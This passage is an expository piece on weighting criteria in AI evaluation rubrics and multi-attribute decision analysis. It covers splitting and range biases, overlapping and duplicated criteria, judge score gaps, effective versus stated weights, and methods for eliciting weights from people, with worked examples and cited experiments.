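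Suppose a builder's preferred weight for safety is 0.70, and a is 0.4. If asked to weight safety and helpfulness as wholes, the builder starts with 0.5 on safety and ends at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.62. If given a flat list of three safety criteria and one helpfulness criterion, the builder starts with 0.75 on safety and ends at 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.72. With the preferred weight of 0.70, model B wins by 0.870 to 0.866. With 0.72, model A wins by 0.874 to 0.872. The margins are tiny, but the way the builder laid out the list changed which model wins.

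The preferred weight can be calculated from the two answers. They differ by 0.10, and the equal shares differ by 0.25, so a = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. The preferred weight is then (0.62 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.70.

Jacobi and Hobbs likewise asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic criteria for expanding a power system, once using a flat list and once using a hierarchy. The results fitted the model, and the researchers used it to estimate corrected weights and check how the correction affected the ranking of the options. However, the correction assumes that the difference between a person's two answers is a bias. If the answers differ because the detailed list reminded the person of a risk, the correction will treat a considered change of mind as a bias.

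Other evidence about the starting point is mixed. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe an earlier study in which the correct weights were known. With two common weighting methods, people gave the less important criteria too much weight and the more important ones too little, as the model predicts. Marttunen and colleagues looked for signs of equal weighting in real environmental and energy decisions and found none. In 96 sets of weights for main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. This is weak evidence against the model, because the model predicts weights that are closer together than people's real preferences, which may have been even further apart than these weights.

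The same review found a different pattern in hierarchies, where people weight the main goals first or weight each branch separately. Suppose one goal has two criteria and another has five, and all seven matter equally. The second goal should then get two and a half times the weight of the first, but people seem reluctant to make main goals that unequal. Across 103 sets of weights from lopsided hierarchies, the average criterion in the smallest branch outweighed the average criterion in the largest branch 71% of the time. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly equal totals. Marttunen and colleagues call this pattern asymmetry bias. It need not be an error, because a goal with many parts may deserve no more weight than a goal with few. Still, moving from a flat list to a tree doesn't guarantee accurate weights, because a tree tends to favour each criterion in the smaller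 branch, whereas a flat list tends to favour the goal with more criteria.

Some analysts hide the narrower criteria until people have weighted the main goals, so that the number of criteria under a goal can't influence its weight. But people may then have only a vague idea of what each goal includes.

### Minor and overlapping criteria

A long list can also let minor criteria outweigh a major one. In three of the real decisions that Marttunen and colleagues studied, with 17 to 27 criteria each, the five to eight lowest-weighted criteria together weighed as much as the highest-weighted one. If all criteria have equal weight, any two outweigh any other one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example about the capital of France, in which a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than an answer that correctly names Paris. If correctness, the heading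 and the closing were the only criteria and had equal weight, the wrong answer would win by 2/3 to 1/3. To prevent this, correctness would need more weight than the other two combined.

In their other example, two answers respond to a question about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria and so earns credit three times for the same thing. Suppose the rubric has one criterion for benefits, one for drawbacks and three for the recommendation. The less informative answer then scores 3/5 and the other 2/5. If the builder merges the three overlapping criteria into one, the less informative answer scores 1/3 and the other 2/3.

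Overlap is harder to notice than a deliberate division. Someone who divides safety into three criteria knows that the three belong together, but overlapping criteria may sit far apart in the list and be worded differently. Marks can help to find them, since the same answers tend to meet overlapping criteria. Agreement between marks is only a clue, though. Good answers may both cite evidence and explain risks, so the marks on those two criteria could agree even though the criteria reward different things.

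These two examples show how uniform weighting can fail. To see how often it does, Yang and colleagues tested different weightings on six collections of answer pairs, each pair labelled with the better answer, while keeping the criteria and marks the same. Uniform weighting picked the better answer between 58.3% and 80.5% of the time, depending on the collection. Their own method, in which a language model compares the importance of criteria two at a time, was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate, though they chose two of its settings separately for each collection, which may have helped it. A rival method that gives correlated criteria less weight, described in a later section, was 0.9 to 2.7 points more accurate than uniform weighting. Uniform weighting therefore causes some wrong verdicts, but for most pairs in these collections the choice of weights made no difference to accuracy.

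### The same benchmark listed five times

Overlap also affects rankings that combine whole benchmarks. Each benchmark acts as a criterion, so listing one twice doubles its weight. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) measured how much this can change a model's rank, using 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only a few benchmarks, about 15 on average. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, the researchers added four exact copies of its scores and ranked the models again. The copies contained no new information, so ideally the ranking would not have changed.

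When the ranking was a plain average of standardised scores, models moved by an average of 5.9 places. A second method placed easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale of ability and then weighted them equally, which reduced the average movement to 1.9 places. A third method used the same scale but gave less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resembled those of many others. For example, if five entries have identical descriptions and nothing else resembles them, each gets a fifth of the normal weight, so together they count as one. This method reduced the average movement to 0.6 places, although at least one model still moved by 44.

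Exact copies are an easy case, because anyone who notices them can delete them. The correction also worked fairly well when Lin and Lin reworded the copies' descriptions, with an average movement of about one place. It did worse than equal weighting when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, with an average movement of 0.76 places against 0.68. This happened because the method had cut the original's weight to a fifth for every model, so the benchmark counted for too little for models that had no scores on the copies. Calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it had scores on reduced the movement to 0.15 places.

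The same problem can arise when some criteria apply only to some prompts. Suppose a builder cuts the weight of each of three overlapping criteria to a third of its original value, but only one of them applies to a particular prompt. The point they were all meant to reward then has only a third of its intended weight on that prompt. The builder can avoid this by dividing the weight only among the criteria that apply.

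Duplicates can also arise unintentionally. When Lin and Lin added repeat measurements by third parties for 13 benchmarks, those benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting. With weights calculated separately for each model, the share rose only from 33.7% to 35.9%.

Unlike a copy, however, a repeat measurement can reduce random error. In a simulation where each ability kept a fixed total weight, adding copies left the error unchanged, while adding independent measurements lowered it. With real data, rankings based on the full collection of benchmarks predicted models' order on left-out benchmarks better than rankings based on ten selected ones. Builders who worry about overlap can therefore keep the related criteria that add information and limit the group's total weight, rather than delete every related criterion.

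The correction for similar descriptions has been shown to reduce how much duplicates move the ranking, but it did not predict the left-out benchmarks significantly better than equal weighting did. Similar descriptions are also not a reliable sign that two tests measure the same thing. In a separate collection of tasks, Lin and Lin found no clear link between how similar two descriptions were and how closely the scores agreed, after accounting for the models' general ability.

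### Language models as weight setters

A language model that assigns weights might share people's splitting bias. This is plausible because research cited by Yang and colleagues found anchoring effects when language models judge several qualities of a text. But their own experiments compare weightings of a fixed list of criteria, so they can't show whether dividing a goal would lead a model to give it more weight.

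Their method can produce such a shift even if the language model makes no mistakes. When one criterion is more important than another, the method is designed to give it a fixed multiple of the other's weight, no matter how much more important it is. If the multiple is 2 and safety is more important than helpfulness, safety gets 2/3 of the weight. Dividing safety into three equally important criteria changes that total. If each of them is still more important than helpfulness, each gets 2/7, and safety's total rises to 6/7. If helpfulness is more important than each of them, each gets 1/5, and safety's total falls to 3/5. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen identified the same problem in weights based only on rankings. Comparing criteria two at a time doesn't remove overlap either, because three criteria that reward the same recommendation can be rated equally important and still get a full weight each.

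Testing a language model for splitting bias would be fairly simple. A researcher could have it weight many rubrics twice, once with a goal as a single criterion and once with that goal divided into several, and compare the goal's weight with the total weight of its parts. The researcher should compare them separately for each rubric, since increases in some rubrics and decreases in others could cancel out in the average.

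## How the spread of scores changes what a weight does

Dividing a goal into several criteria can change its weight, but a weight's effect can also change while the list of criteria stays the same. A weight multiplies a score, so its effect depends on the scale of that score. A builder who stretches one criterion's scale and keeps its weight changes how much that criterion counts relative to the others, perhaps without noticing.

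### The range principle

Decision analysts often score each criterion from 0 for the worst option present to 100 for the best. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, use the search for a flat to show how this affects weights. Suppose a tenant values a cut in rent from $300 to $280 as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. The rent cut adds 10 points to the rent score, and the shorter distance adds 50 to the distance score. For the two to count equally, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If 5 and 15 miles were the best and worst distances on offer, the same ten miles would add 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight, even though the tenant's preferences had not changed.

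The range of a criterion is the distance between the worst and best scores on it. According to the range principle, a builder who rescales the scores to the best and worst options present must multiply each weight by the ratio of the new range to the old one. Dividing by the total then makes the weights sum to 1 again:

new weight of criterion i = wᵢ(rᵢ/Rᵢ) / [w₁(r₁/R₁) + … + wₘ(rₘ/Rₘ)]

Here Rᵢ is the range of the old scale and rᵢ is the range of the new one. In this form, the rule assumes that every unit on the old scale is worth the same.

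In the two-model example, pass rates run from 0 to 100%, so the old range is 100 points for both criteria. The new ranges are the gaps between the two models, 8 points on safety and 20 on helpfulness. Rescaling gives model A a 1 on safety and a 0 on helpfulness, and gives model B a 0 on safety and a 1 on helpfulness. Suppose the builder has set the weights at 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness.

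| Scores used | Weight of safety | Weight of helpfulness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.828 | 0.86 |
| Rescaled, weights unchanged | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rescaled, weights corrected | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

B wins on the raw pass rates, but A wins after rescaling because its 8-point lead in safety becomes the same size as B's 20-point lead in helpfulness, and safety has the larger weight. A point of safety was worth 1.5 points of helpfulness before rescaling and is worth 3.75 after it. To correct the weights, the builder multiplies the safety weight, 0.6, by 0.08 to get 0.048 and the helpfulness weight, 0.4, by 0.20 to get 0.08, then divides each result by their total, 0.128. B wins again with the corrected weights, which are 0.375 for safety and 0.625 for helpfulness.

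Without the correction, the order of A and B can depend on a third model. Suppose we add a model C that passes 50% of prompts on safety and 70% on helpfulness. The safety scale now runs from 50% to 98%, so B's 90% becomes 0.83 instead of 0. With the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 as before, B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.6. Adding C reverses the order of A and B, even though C is worse than B on both criteria. Averages of standardised scores, like those Lin and Lin tested, can have the same problem, because standardising divides each score by a measure of the spread among the models included.

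### What people do when a range changes

The correction takes a few lines of arithmetic, but analysts usually get weights by asking people for their judgment. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people's judgments follow the rule. They had 24 psychology students weight six criteria for choosing a flat and six for siting a natural gas plant. The students then repeated both tasks with a wider or narrower range on one criterion, such as the number of break-ins. Their instructions were to take ranges into account. Four students couldn't follow the procedure, and the other 20 produced 40 revised weights. Only 19 of those weights had moved in the right direction, and one was correct.

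Most of the required changes were small and easy to miss, so a second experiment used two criteria and a large change. Students read that in a choice of car, gas mileage had a weight of 0.667 and the car's weight in pounds had a weight of 0.333. Then every car's mileage doubled, which doubled the range of mileages. The ratio of the weights should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1, giving mileage a weight of 0.8. Of 34 students who were asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave exactly the right answer. The researchers told a second group that a change was necessary, and 14 of those students moved the weight the wrong way while seven moved it the right way, though the wording seems to have confused many of them.

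Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured how far people fall short. Their range sensitivity index (RSI) divides the adjustment people make by the adjustment theory requires, so 1 is correct and 0 is no adjustment. The index is based on the ratio of a criterion's weight to the combined weight of all the others, or w/(1 − w):

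RSI = (new ratio − original ratio) / (correct ratio − original ratio)

In the two-model example, the original safety weight of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.5, and the correct weight of 0.375 gives 0.6. Lowering the weight to 0.5 gives a ratio of 1 and an RSI of (1 − 1.5) / (0.6 − 1.5), or 0.56. The rescaled scores tie at that weight, and any builder with a lower RSI would rank A first.

Many people would. Monat, who collected the published results, reports that von Nitzsch and Weber's RSIs ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. With an RSI of 0.34, the builder would lower the safety weight only to about 0.54, and A would still win. People adjusted too little with both methods that von Nitzsch and Weber tested, and the bias was larger when people stated the ratios between weights directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression.

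The wording of the question also matters. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking in two experiments. Direct questions about importance had an RSI of 0.12, according to Monat's summary. Swing weights, for which people judge how much it is worth to move from the worst to the best score on each criterion, had an RSI of 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one criterion would make up for a loss on another, had RSIs between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer argues that people take ranges into account to the extent that the task makes them compare differences in value across criteria, which a direct question about importance does not require.

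Monat reports that Beattie and Baron (1991) found no sensitivity to ranges in five of six experiments. In the other experiment, the weights responded substantially to the range, but it used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. Perhaps people judge a familiar criterion against their own idea of its normal range, and use the range they are shown only when they have no such idea. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had suggested something similar to explain why people can rank criteria by importance before seeing any options. If so, a rubric builder who assigns a weight to "safety" probably has in mind a range that nobody else knows.

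Goldstein (1990), however, found that graduate students did adjust their weights when the range of rents among flats changed, but did not calculate whether they adjusted them enough. Wrong weights also do not always lead to a wrong choice. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights and the correct weights gave different best options in only three of 40 cases.

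### A car that costs $200 less

The danger is greatest when a criterion has a large weight but the options barely differ on it. Monat constructed an example in which a buyer choosing between three cars gives price a weight of 0.7.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (weight 0.7) | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon (0.1) | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance out of 10 (0.1) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
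| Style out of 10 (0.1) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Score with no correction (RSI of 0) | 3.0 | 4.08 | 7.0 |
| Score with partial correction (RSI of 0.62) | 4.94 | 3.47 | 5.07 |
| Score with full correction (RSI of 1) | 8.21 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

The scores come from rescaling each row so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10. The Cavalier is $200 cheaper than the Accord but worse in every other way, so it gets 10 for price and 0 for everything else. With uncorrected weights, it still wins by 7.0 to 3.0. (The paper mistakenly prints the Accord's score as 0.3.)

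To correct the weights, Monat assumes that the buyer was thinking of an $8,000 price range when calling price so important. The actual range is $200, a fortieth of that. The ranges of the other three criteria shrink only to between a fifth and three-tenths of their original size, so price loses far more weight than they do, falling from 0.7 to 0.179. With the corrected weights, the Accord wins easily.

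The original weights already imply this result. If saving $8,000 is worth seven times as much as going from the worst to the best performance, then the whole performance scale is worth about $1,140. The Accord's three-point lead on that scale is worth about $340, which alone is more than the $200.

A partial correction can still leave the Cavalier ahead, as it does with an RSI of 0.62, which gives a price weight of 0.507. The Accord wins only when the price weight drops below 0.5, which takes an RSI of about 0.63. Fischer's swing weights would fall just short of that RSI, and his trade-off weights would just reach it. Monat built this extreme example to show the failure, so it isn't evidence of how often real decisions go wrong in this way.

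### Fixed scales or swing weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt proposed two remedies. Analysts could drop the word "importance" and ask about steps from the worst to the best score, or they could keep the word and define the scales to cover a plausible set of options rather than the available ones.

Monat favours the second and calls the two kinds of scale local and global. A local scale runs from the worst to the best option present. A global scale has fixed ends that come from the person's wider experience or expectations. The car buyer might give a price of $20,000 a 0 and a price of $12,000 a 10. The three cars then score 4.875, 5 and 5.125 on price, and the difference is too small to matter even with a weight of 0.7. The buyer can keep the importance weights because the scale already accounts for the small spread in prices.

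Monat tested this on 42 graduate students and staff, who each used both methods to rank three cars whose prices again differed by no more than $200. With global scales and importance weights, all 42 ranked the Accord first, the Saturn second and the Cavalier third. With local scales and swing weights, 41 still ranked the Accord first, but six preferred the Cavalier to the Saturn. The difference was larger in a similar experiment with televisions, where 100% ranked the second and third sets in the expected order using the first method and 76.7% did using the second. In an experiment with electric guitars, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The errors seem to have occurred because people didn't lower their swing weights enough. In the car experiment, the median swing weight for price was 0.11 among people whose two rankings agreed and 0.33 among the rest, although both groups saw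 the same $200 price range.

These results are less decisive than they look. The Saturn costs $100 more than the Cavalier, does one more mile per gallon and scores one more point for style. Someone who would rather have the $100 isn't making a mistake, but Monat counts that preference as one. Monat also chose situations in which local scales were likely to fail.

Global scales also require judgments. The worst price that participants could imagine for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the best from $10,000 to $22,000. The wider someone's price scale, the less each dollar counts for a given weight. So two people who give price the same importance weight can have very different exchange rates.

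The argument for swing weights is that the question includes the range, so the person and the formula use the same scale. With importance weights, the analyst has to assume that the range the person has in mind matches the ends of the global scale. Monat thinks it does but acknowledges that nobody has confirmed it. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights from other ranges, though Monat objects that their intuitive ranges were local ones. Fischer's RSI for swing weights was 0.62, which is too low but five times the figure for direct importance.

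A builder can also combine the two remedies and ask for swing weights on a global scale. A swing weight describes the value of moving across the whole scale, so the range is counted only once as long as the question and the scores use the same ends. Monat doubts that the combination is wise, because it appears to account for the range twice. The builder would ask the car buyer how a drop in price from $20,000 to $12,000 compares with a rise in performance from 0 to 10. The range is then explicit, and the weights remain valid when the buyer adds another car to the list.

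### Criteria that nearly every model passes

Raw pass rates are already on a global scale, since they run from 0 to 100% whichever models are compared. Using them avoids the rescaling problem, but the builder still has to consider the right range when setting weights. Suppose a builder looks at the two models' results and decides that A's 8-point lead on safety is worth more than B's 20-point lead on helpfulness, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4. On raw pass rates, this judgment requires a safety weight of 0.79, and A wins 0.900 to 0.879, but if the builder enters 0.6 as the safety weight, B wins.

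Even a correct weight has little effect when the models' scores on that criterion are close together. A criterion can contribute at most its weight times its range to the gap between two models. If safety has a weight of 0.9 and the models pass 99% and 98% of the time, safety contributes 0.009 in favor of the first model. If helpfulness has the remaining 0.1 and the second model leads on it by 80% to 60%, helpfulness contributes 0.02 in favor of the second. The second model therefore wins, although someone who read only the weights would think that the rubric was almost entirely about safety.

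A criterion that every model passes can't separate models, whatever its weight. It raises every score and shrinks the gaps between them. If the two-model rubric gained a third criterion that both models always met, and all three had equal weight, A would score 0.86 and B 0.90, and B's lead would fall from 0.06 to 0.04.

Rubrics drift toward this state as models improve. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that rubric rewards become less informative as answers approach the limit of what the criteria can distinguish. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, therefore advise leaving out basic criteria that any existing model would pass. Their software has a language model draft five rubrics and checks each criterion against sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. It keeps the rubric with the highest average "strong–weak edge", which is the stronger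 model's pass rate minus the weaker one's. It may then add criteria from the other four, but not any that every sample answer passed. Across five benchmarks, scores from its rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best rival method did.

This advice is risky for a safety rubric. A future model may fail a criterion that all of today's models pass, and if the builder has deleted that criterion, nobody will see the failure. The software also deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, on the assumption that a criterion on which the better model does worse is probably a bad one. But a more capable model can be worse in some real respect, and the rule would then delete the evidence. One solution is to keep such criteria and report their pass rates separately, without expecting them to affect the ranking. Monat points out that when every design for a bridge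 far exceeds the safety standard, safety remains vital and only the small differences in it have become unimportant.

### When the judge's scores have different gaps

Differences in scale also arise inside the grading process. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use software tools by giving it two rewards. One was 0 or 1 for correct formatting, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 for correct tool calls. Adding the two gives them equal nominal weights, but the second can change the total by six points and the first by only one. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, warns more generally that rewards with high variance can dominate a weighted sum even when the others have substantial weights.

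To fix this, Liu and colleagues standardise each reward among a group of answers to the same prompt before applying the weights and adding. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and coding, this consistently worked better than adding the rewards first. They also found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model in training often optimises mainly for that objective, regardless of the weights.

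Rubric scores can have the same problem when the judge gives a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's "reward gain" as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight times this gap. If two criteria have equal weights but the gap is 20 points on one and 5 on the other, the first has four times the influence.

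The gap matters for yes-or-no verdicts too, where it equals the share of deserving answers that the judge passes minus the share of undeserving answers that it passes. A judge that made no mistakes would have a gap of 1 on every criterion. When the researchers converted the scores of Mistral-7B, a small open model, into yes-or-no verdicts, the average gap was 0.71. At that gap, a ten-point criterion adds only about seven points, on average, to the difference between answers that meet it and answers that don't.

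The researchers tried the obvious fix, rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gap, and the rankings got worse. They rescaled using the true labels, which a real builder wouldn't have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

A judge's scores also contain noise, and dividing by a small gap enlarges it. In an invented example, the gap is 20 points on "cites a source" and only 2 on "is persuasive", while individual scores on both criteria typically stray from their average by 2. Persuasiveness has little influence on the raw total, which is fortunate because the judge can hardly tell which answers are persuasive. After the builder divides each score by its gap, both gaps are 1, but the noise is 0.1 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, so a typical random error about persuasiveness changes the total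 as much as citing a source does.

Unequal gaps therefore did some good by reducing the influence of the criteria that the judge was worst at grading, but they also did harm. The raw scores ranked a pair of answers correctly 99.00% of the time when the imbalance favoured the better answer, and 86.44% of the time when it favoured the worse one. The researchers' own method leaves the gaps unequal but cuts off extreme scores, so that no single criterion can change the total too much. It ordered 77.22% of the groups correctly. Standardising probably worked for Liu and colleagues because their rewards came largely from checks against known answers, which leave less noise to enlarge.

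These percentages depend on treating all criteria as equally important, because the "right" order ranks answers by how many criteria they truly meet. The researchers also report that the benchmark's official weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten comparisons, but a test that counts each criterion once can't show whether unequal weights are justified.

### Stated weights and effective weights

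A criterion's effective weight is its influence on differences in the total score. It depends on both the stated weight and how much scores on that criterion vary. The same is true of composite indices, which combine several statistics into one score for a country or university. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of each of the other two, and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total and each of the others for about 11%.

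Correlations between criteria also matter. Suppose the dean standardises the scores so that their variances are equal, but people who teach well also tend to do well at administration, with a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. The weight on each of the two related criteria also increases the other's influence on the total, as happens with overlapping criteria in a rubric.

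Paruolo and colleagues compared stated weights with measured influence in six published indices. Their measure is the share of the variation in the total that would disappear, on average, if one component were held fixed. The two rarely matched:

- In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for life expectancy and for income. All four components had about the same influence, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The researchers call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".
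- In a university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.
- In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights of 2/7. Fixing one would have removed roughly two-thirds of the variation, and fixing the other about a tenth, because some components were negatively correlated.

Changing the weights couldn't fix four of the five indices on which it was tried, because no set of positive weights would have given the components the influence that the stated weights implied.

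An older measure, from research on psychological testing, is easier to calculate for a rubric. It divides the covariance between a criterion's weighted score and the total score by the variance of the total, and the results sum to 1 across all criteria. For models A and B with equal weights, helpfulness gets 1.67 and safety gets −0.67. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their own measure partly because negative shares are hard to interpret, but here the negative sign is informative because it shows that the safety scores favored the model that lost.

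Stated weights can be right even when they differ from effective weights. If the stated weights are exchange rates, a criterion on which the models barely differ should have little influence on the ranking. Giving safety and helpfulness equal influence over the gap between A and B would require a safety weight of 0.71, because 0.71 × 8 is about the same as 0.29 × 20. That weight comes from the two models' results, not from a judgment of what safety is worth. If B's pass rate on safety rose to 97%, equal influence would require a safety weight of 0.95. Each point of safety would then be worth 20 points of helpfulness instead of 2.5, only because B had become safer.

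## How to ask people for weights, and why their answers disagree

A builder can't tell from models' results how much a point of safety is worth, so they have to ask people. Decision analysts have several standard ways of asking. The same person usually gives different weights when asked in different ways, and sometimes the difference changes which option ranks first.

### The questions

Many AI rubrics use direct rating. The builder asks, "How important is this criterion, on a scale from 1 to 10?", and divides each rating by the total. *PanCanBench* and *PRBench* both work roughly this way. *PRBench* has its experts choose a severity level before a number, which, according to the paper, helps reduce noise and inconsistency.

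In point allocation, the builder asks an expert to divide 100 points among the criteria according to how much each should count. Because the total is fixed, the expert can raise one weight only by lowering another, whereas in direct rating an expert can give every criterion a 9.

In the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique (SMART), the expert ranks the criteria and gives the lowest-ranked one 10 points. The builder then asks, "If that one is worth 10, how much is each of the others worth?" *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) tested a version in which people rank improvements from the worst to the best score on each criterion, which ties the weights to the range of scores.

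In swing weighting, the builder asks an expert, "Imagine a model with the worst score on every criterion. If you could raise one criterion to its best score, which would you choose?" That improvement gets 100 points. The expert then picks the next most valuable improvement, gives it a number below 100, and continues until every criterion has a number.

A trade-off question describes two hypothetical options that differ on two criteria. The expert adjusts one of the scores until both options seem equally good, and the builder works out the ratio of the two weights from the answer. Three such answers are enough for four criteria, since the weights must also sum to 1.

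The least demanding method asks only for a ranking: "Put these improvements in order, from most to least valuable." A formula then supplies the numbers. A common choice is the rank-order centroid:

wᵢ = (1/m) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/m)

Here i is a criterion's place in the ranking and m is the number of criteria. Four criteria get weights of about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. These are the averages of four extreme weightings that fit the ranking: all the weight on the top criterion, equal weight on the top two, equal weight on the top three, and equal weight on all four. Everyone who gives the same ranking gets the same weights, however strong their preferences are. If an expert rated the four criteria at 10, 8, 6 and 4, direct rating would give weights of 0.36, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14, so the top criterion would get 0.36 if the builder used the ratings and about 0.52 if the builder used only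 their order.

### Swing and trade-off questions for two models

Suppose model A passes 98% of prompts on safety and 60% on helpfulness, and model B passes 90% and 80%. To get swing weights, the builder describes a model with the worse score on each criterion, 90% on safety and 60% on helpfulness, and asks the expert which score to improve first. The expert chooses to raise safety to 98%, so that improvement gets 100 points, and says that raising helpfulness to 80% is worth 50 points.

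Dividing each criterion's points by the total gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33, but these apply to scores that run from 0 for the worse model to 1 for the better one. To weight raw pass rates, the builder must divide each criterion's points by its range. That gives 100/8, or 12.5, per percentage point of safety and 50/20, or 2.5, per percentage point of helpfulness. This 5 to 1 ratio makes the weights about 0.83 and 0.17, and A scores higher, 0.917 to 0.883.

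In this example, the number 50 has no effect on the winner. Raising safety first produces model A's scores (98% on safety and 60% on helpfulness), while raising helpfulness first produces model B's (90% and 80%), so by choosing safety the expert has already said that A is better. The number begins to matter when there is a third model, such as a model D that passes 96% on safety and 72% on helpfulness. With the helpfulness improvement at 50 points, D beats A by 0.920 to 0.917. At 30 points, A beats D by 0.939 to 0.934. The order reverses at about 42, and few people could say with confidence whether they meant 40 or 45.

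The builder can check the weights with a trade-off question, such as "One model passes 90% on safety and 80% on helpfulness. Another passes only 60% on helpfulness. What safety pass rate would make it just as good?" If the expert says 94%, then 4 points of safety make up for 20 points of helpfulness, which is the same 5 to 1 ratio. If the expert says 92%, the ratio is 10 to 1 and A beats D, so the two methods would produce different best models.

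The check assumes that each percentage point of safety is worth the same. If the expert cares more about the rise from 94% to 98% than about the rise from 90% to 94%, the calculation must allow for that. Swing weights don't have this problem because they depend only on the value of moving between the two ends of the scale.

### When the same people use several methods

In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, Schoemaker and Waid (1982) had 70 people judge hypothetical college applicants on two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. They obtained weights in four ways: running a regression on people's overall judgments, asking trade-off questions, having people compare two criteria at a time, and having them divide 100 points among the criteria. They also tried equal weights. The methods gave systematically different weights. According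 to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights were closest together when people divided points and furthest apart when they compared criteria in pairs.

Each participant also compared 20 pairs of applicants, which let the researchers test how well each set of weights predicted those choices. On average, equal weighting did clearly worse than the other methods, which all did about the same. This is one of the few direct tests of whether equal weighting matches people's preferences, though Schoemaker and Waid note that their result differs from the general literature.

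Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked 200 people to weight criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site. They compared swing weights, trade-offs, direct ratios between weights, and "pricing out", in which people put a sum of money on each improvement. No method did best on every test:

- Trade-off answers were the least consistent with one another.
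- Swing weights and direct ratios were quite consistent and agreed fairly well, while pricing out gave results unlike the others.
- Pricing out came closest to weights that managers at the US Department of Energy had given.

The researchers treat the last result as a point in favour of pricing out, but this is doubtful, since managers and the public may want different things. The result for trade-offs is more troubling. Trade-off questions come closest to asking for an exchange rate, and Fischer found that people's answers to them take the range into account fairly well, but the questions seem to be hard to answer. Schoemaker and Waid also found that the more difficult people found a method, the less they trusted it.

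The largest of these experiments ran on the internet. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people, mostly students, each think of three jobs they might take and choose two to five criteria for comparing them. Each person then used five weighting methods in random order. The table shows how far apart the weights were. In the pairwise method, people say which of two criteria is more important and pick a phrase for how much more, and the phrase stands for a number. (The next section explains how these numbers become weights.)

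| Method | Average ratio of the highest weight to the second highest | Average ratio of the highest weight to the lowest, with five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 1.31 to 1.62 | 3.9 |
| SMART | 1.46 to 1.83 | 6.2 |
| Swing weighting | 1.23 to 1.45 | 3.5 |
| Trade-offs | 1.36 to 1.56 | 4.8 |
| Pairwise, standard scale | 3.76 to 3.93 | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Pairwise, balanced scale | 2.17 to 2.44 | 5.6 to 6.5 |

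The two pairwise scales use the same phrases with different numbers. "Strongly more important" means a ratio of 5 on the standard scale and 2.33 on the balanced one. People used most of the phrases about equally often on both scales. If they had a definite ratio in mind, they should have picked stronger phrases on the balanced scale, where each phrase stood for a smaller number. The researchers' choice of numbers therefore largely determined the weights. AI builders face the same problem when they turn labels such as "critical" into points.

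Weights from other methods also depended on which numbers came easily to people. With swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and 2% used numbers below 10. Someone who gives two criteria 100 and 80 might give three criteria 100, 80 and 50. The longer list raises the ratio of highest to lowest weight from 1.25 to 2. This is further evidence that people's numbers mostly reflect a ranking.

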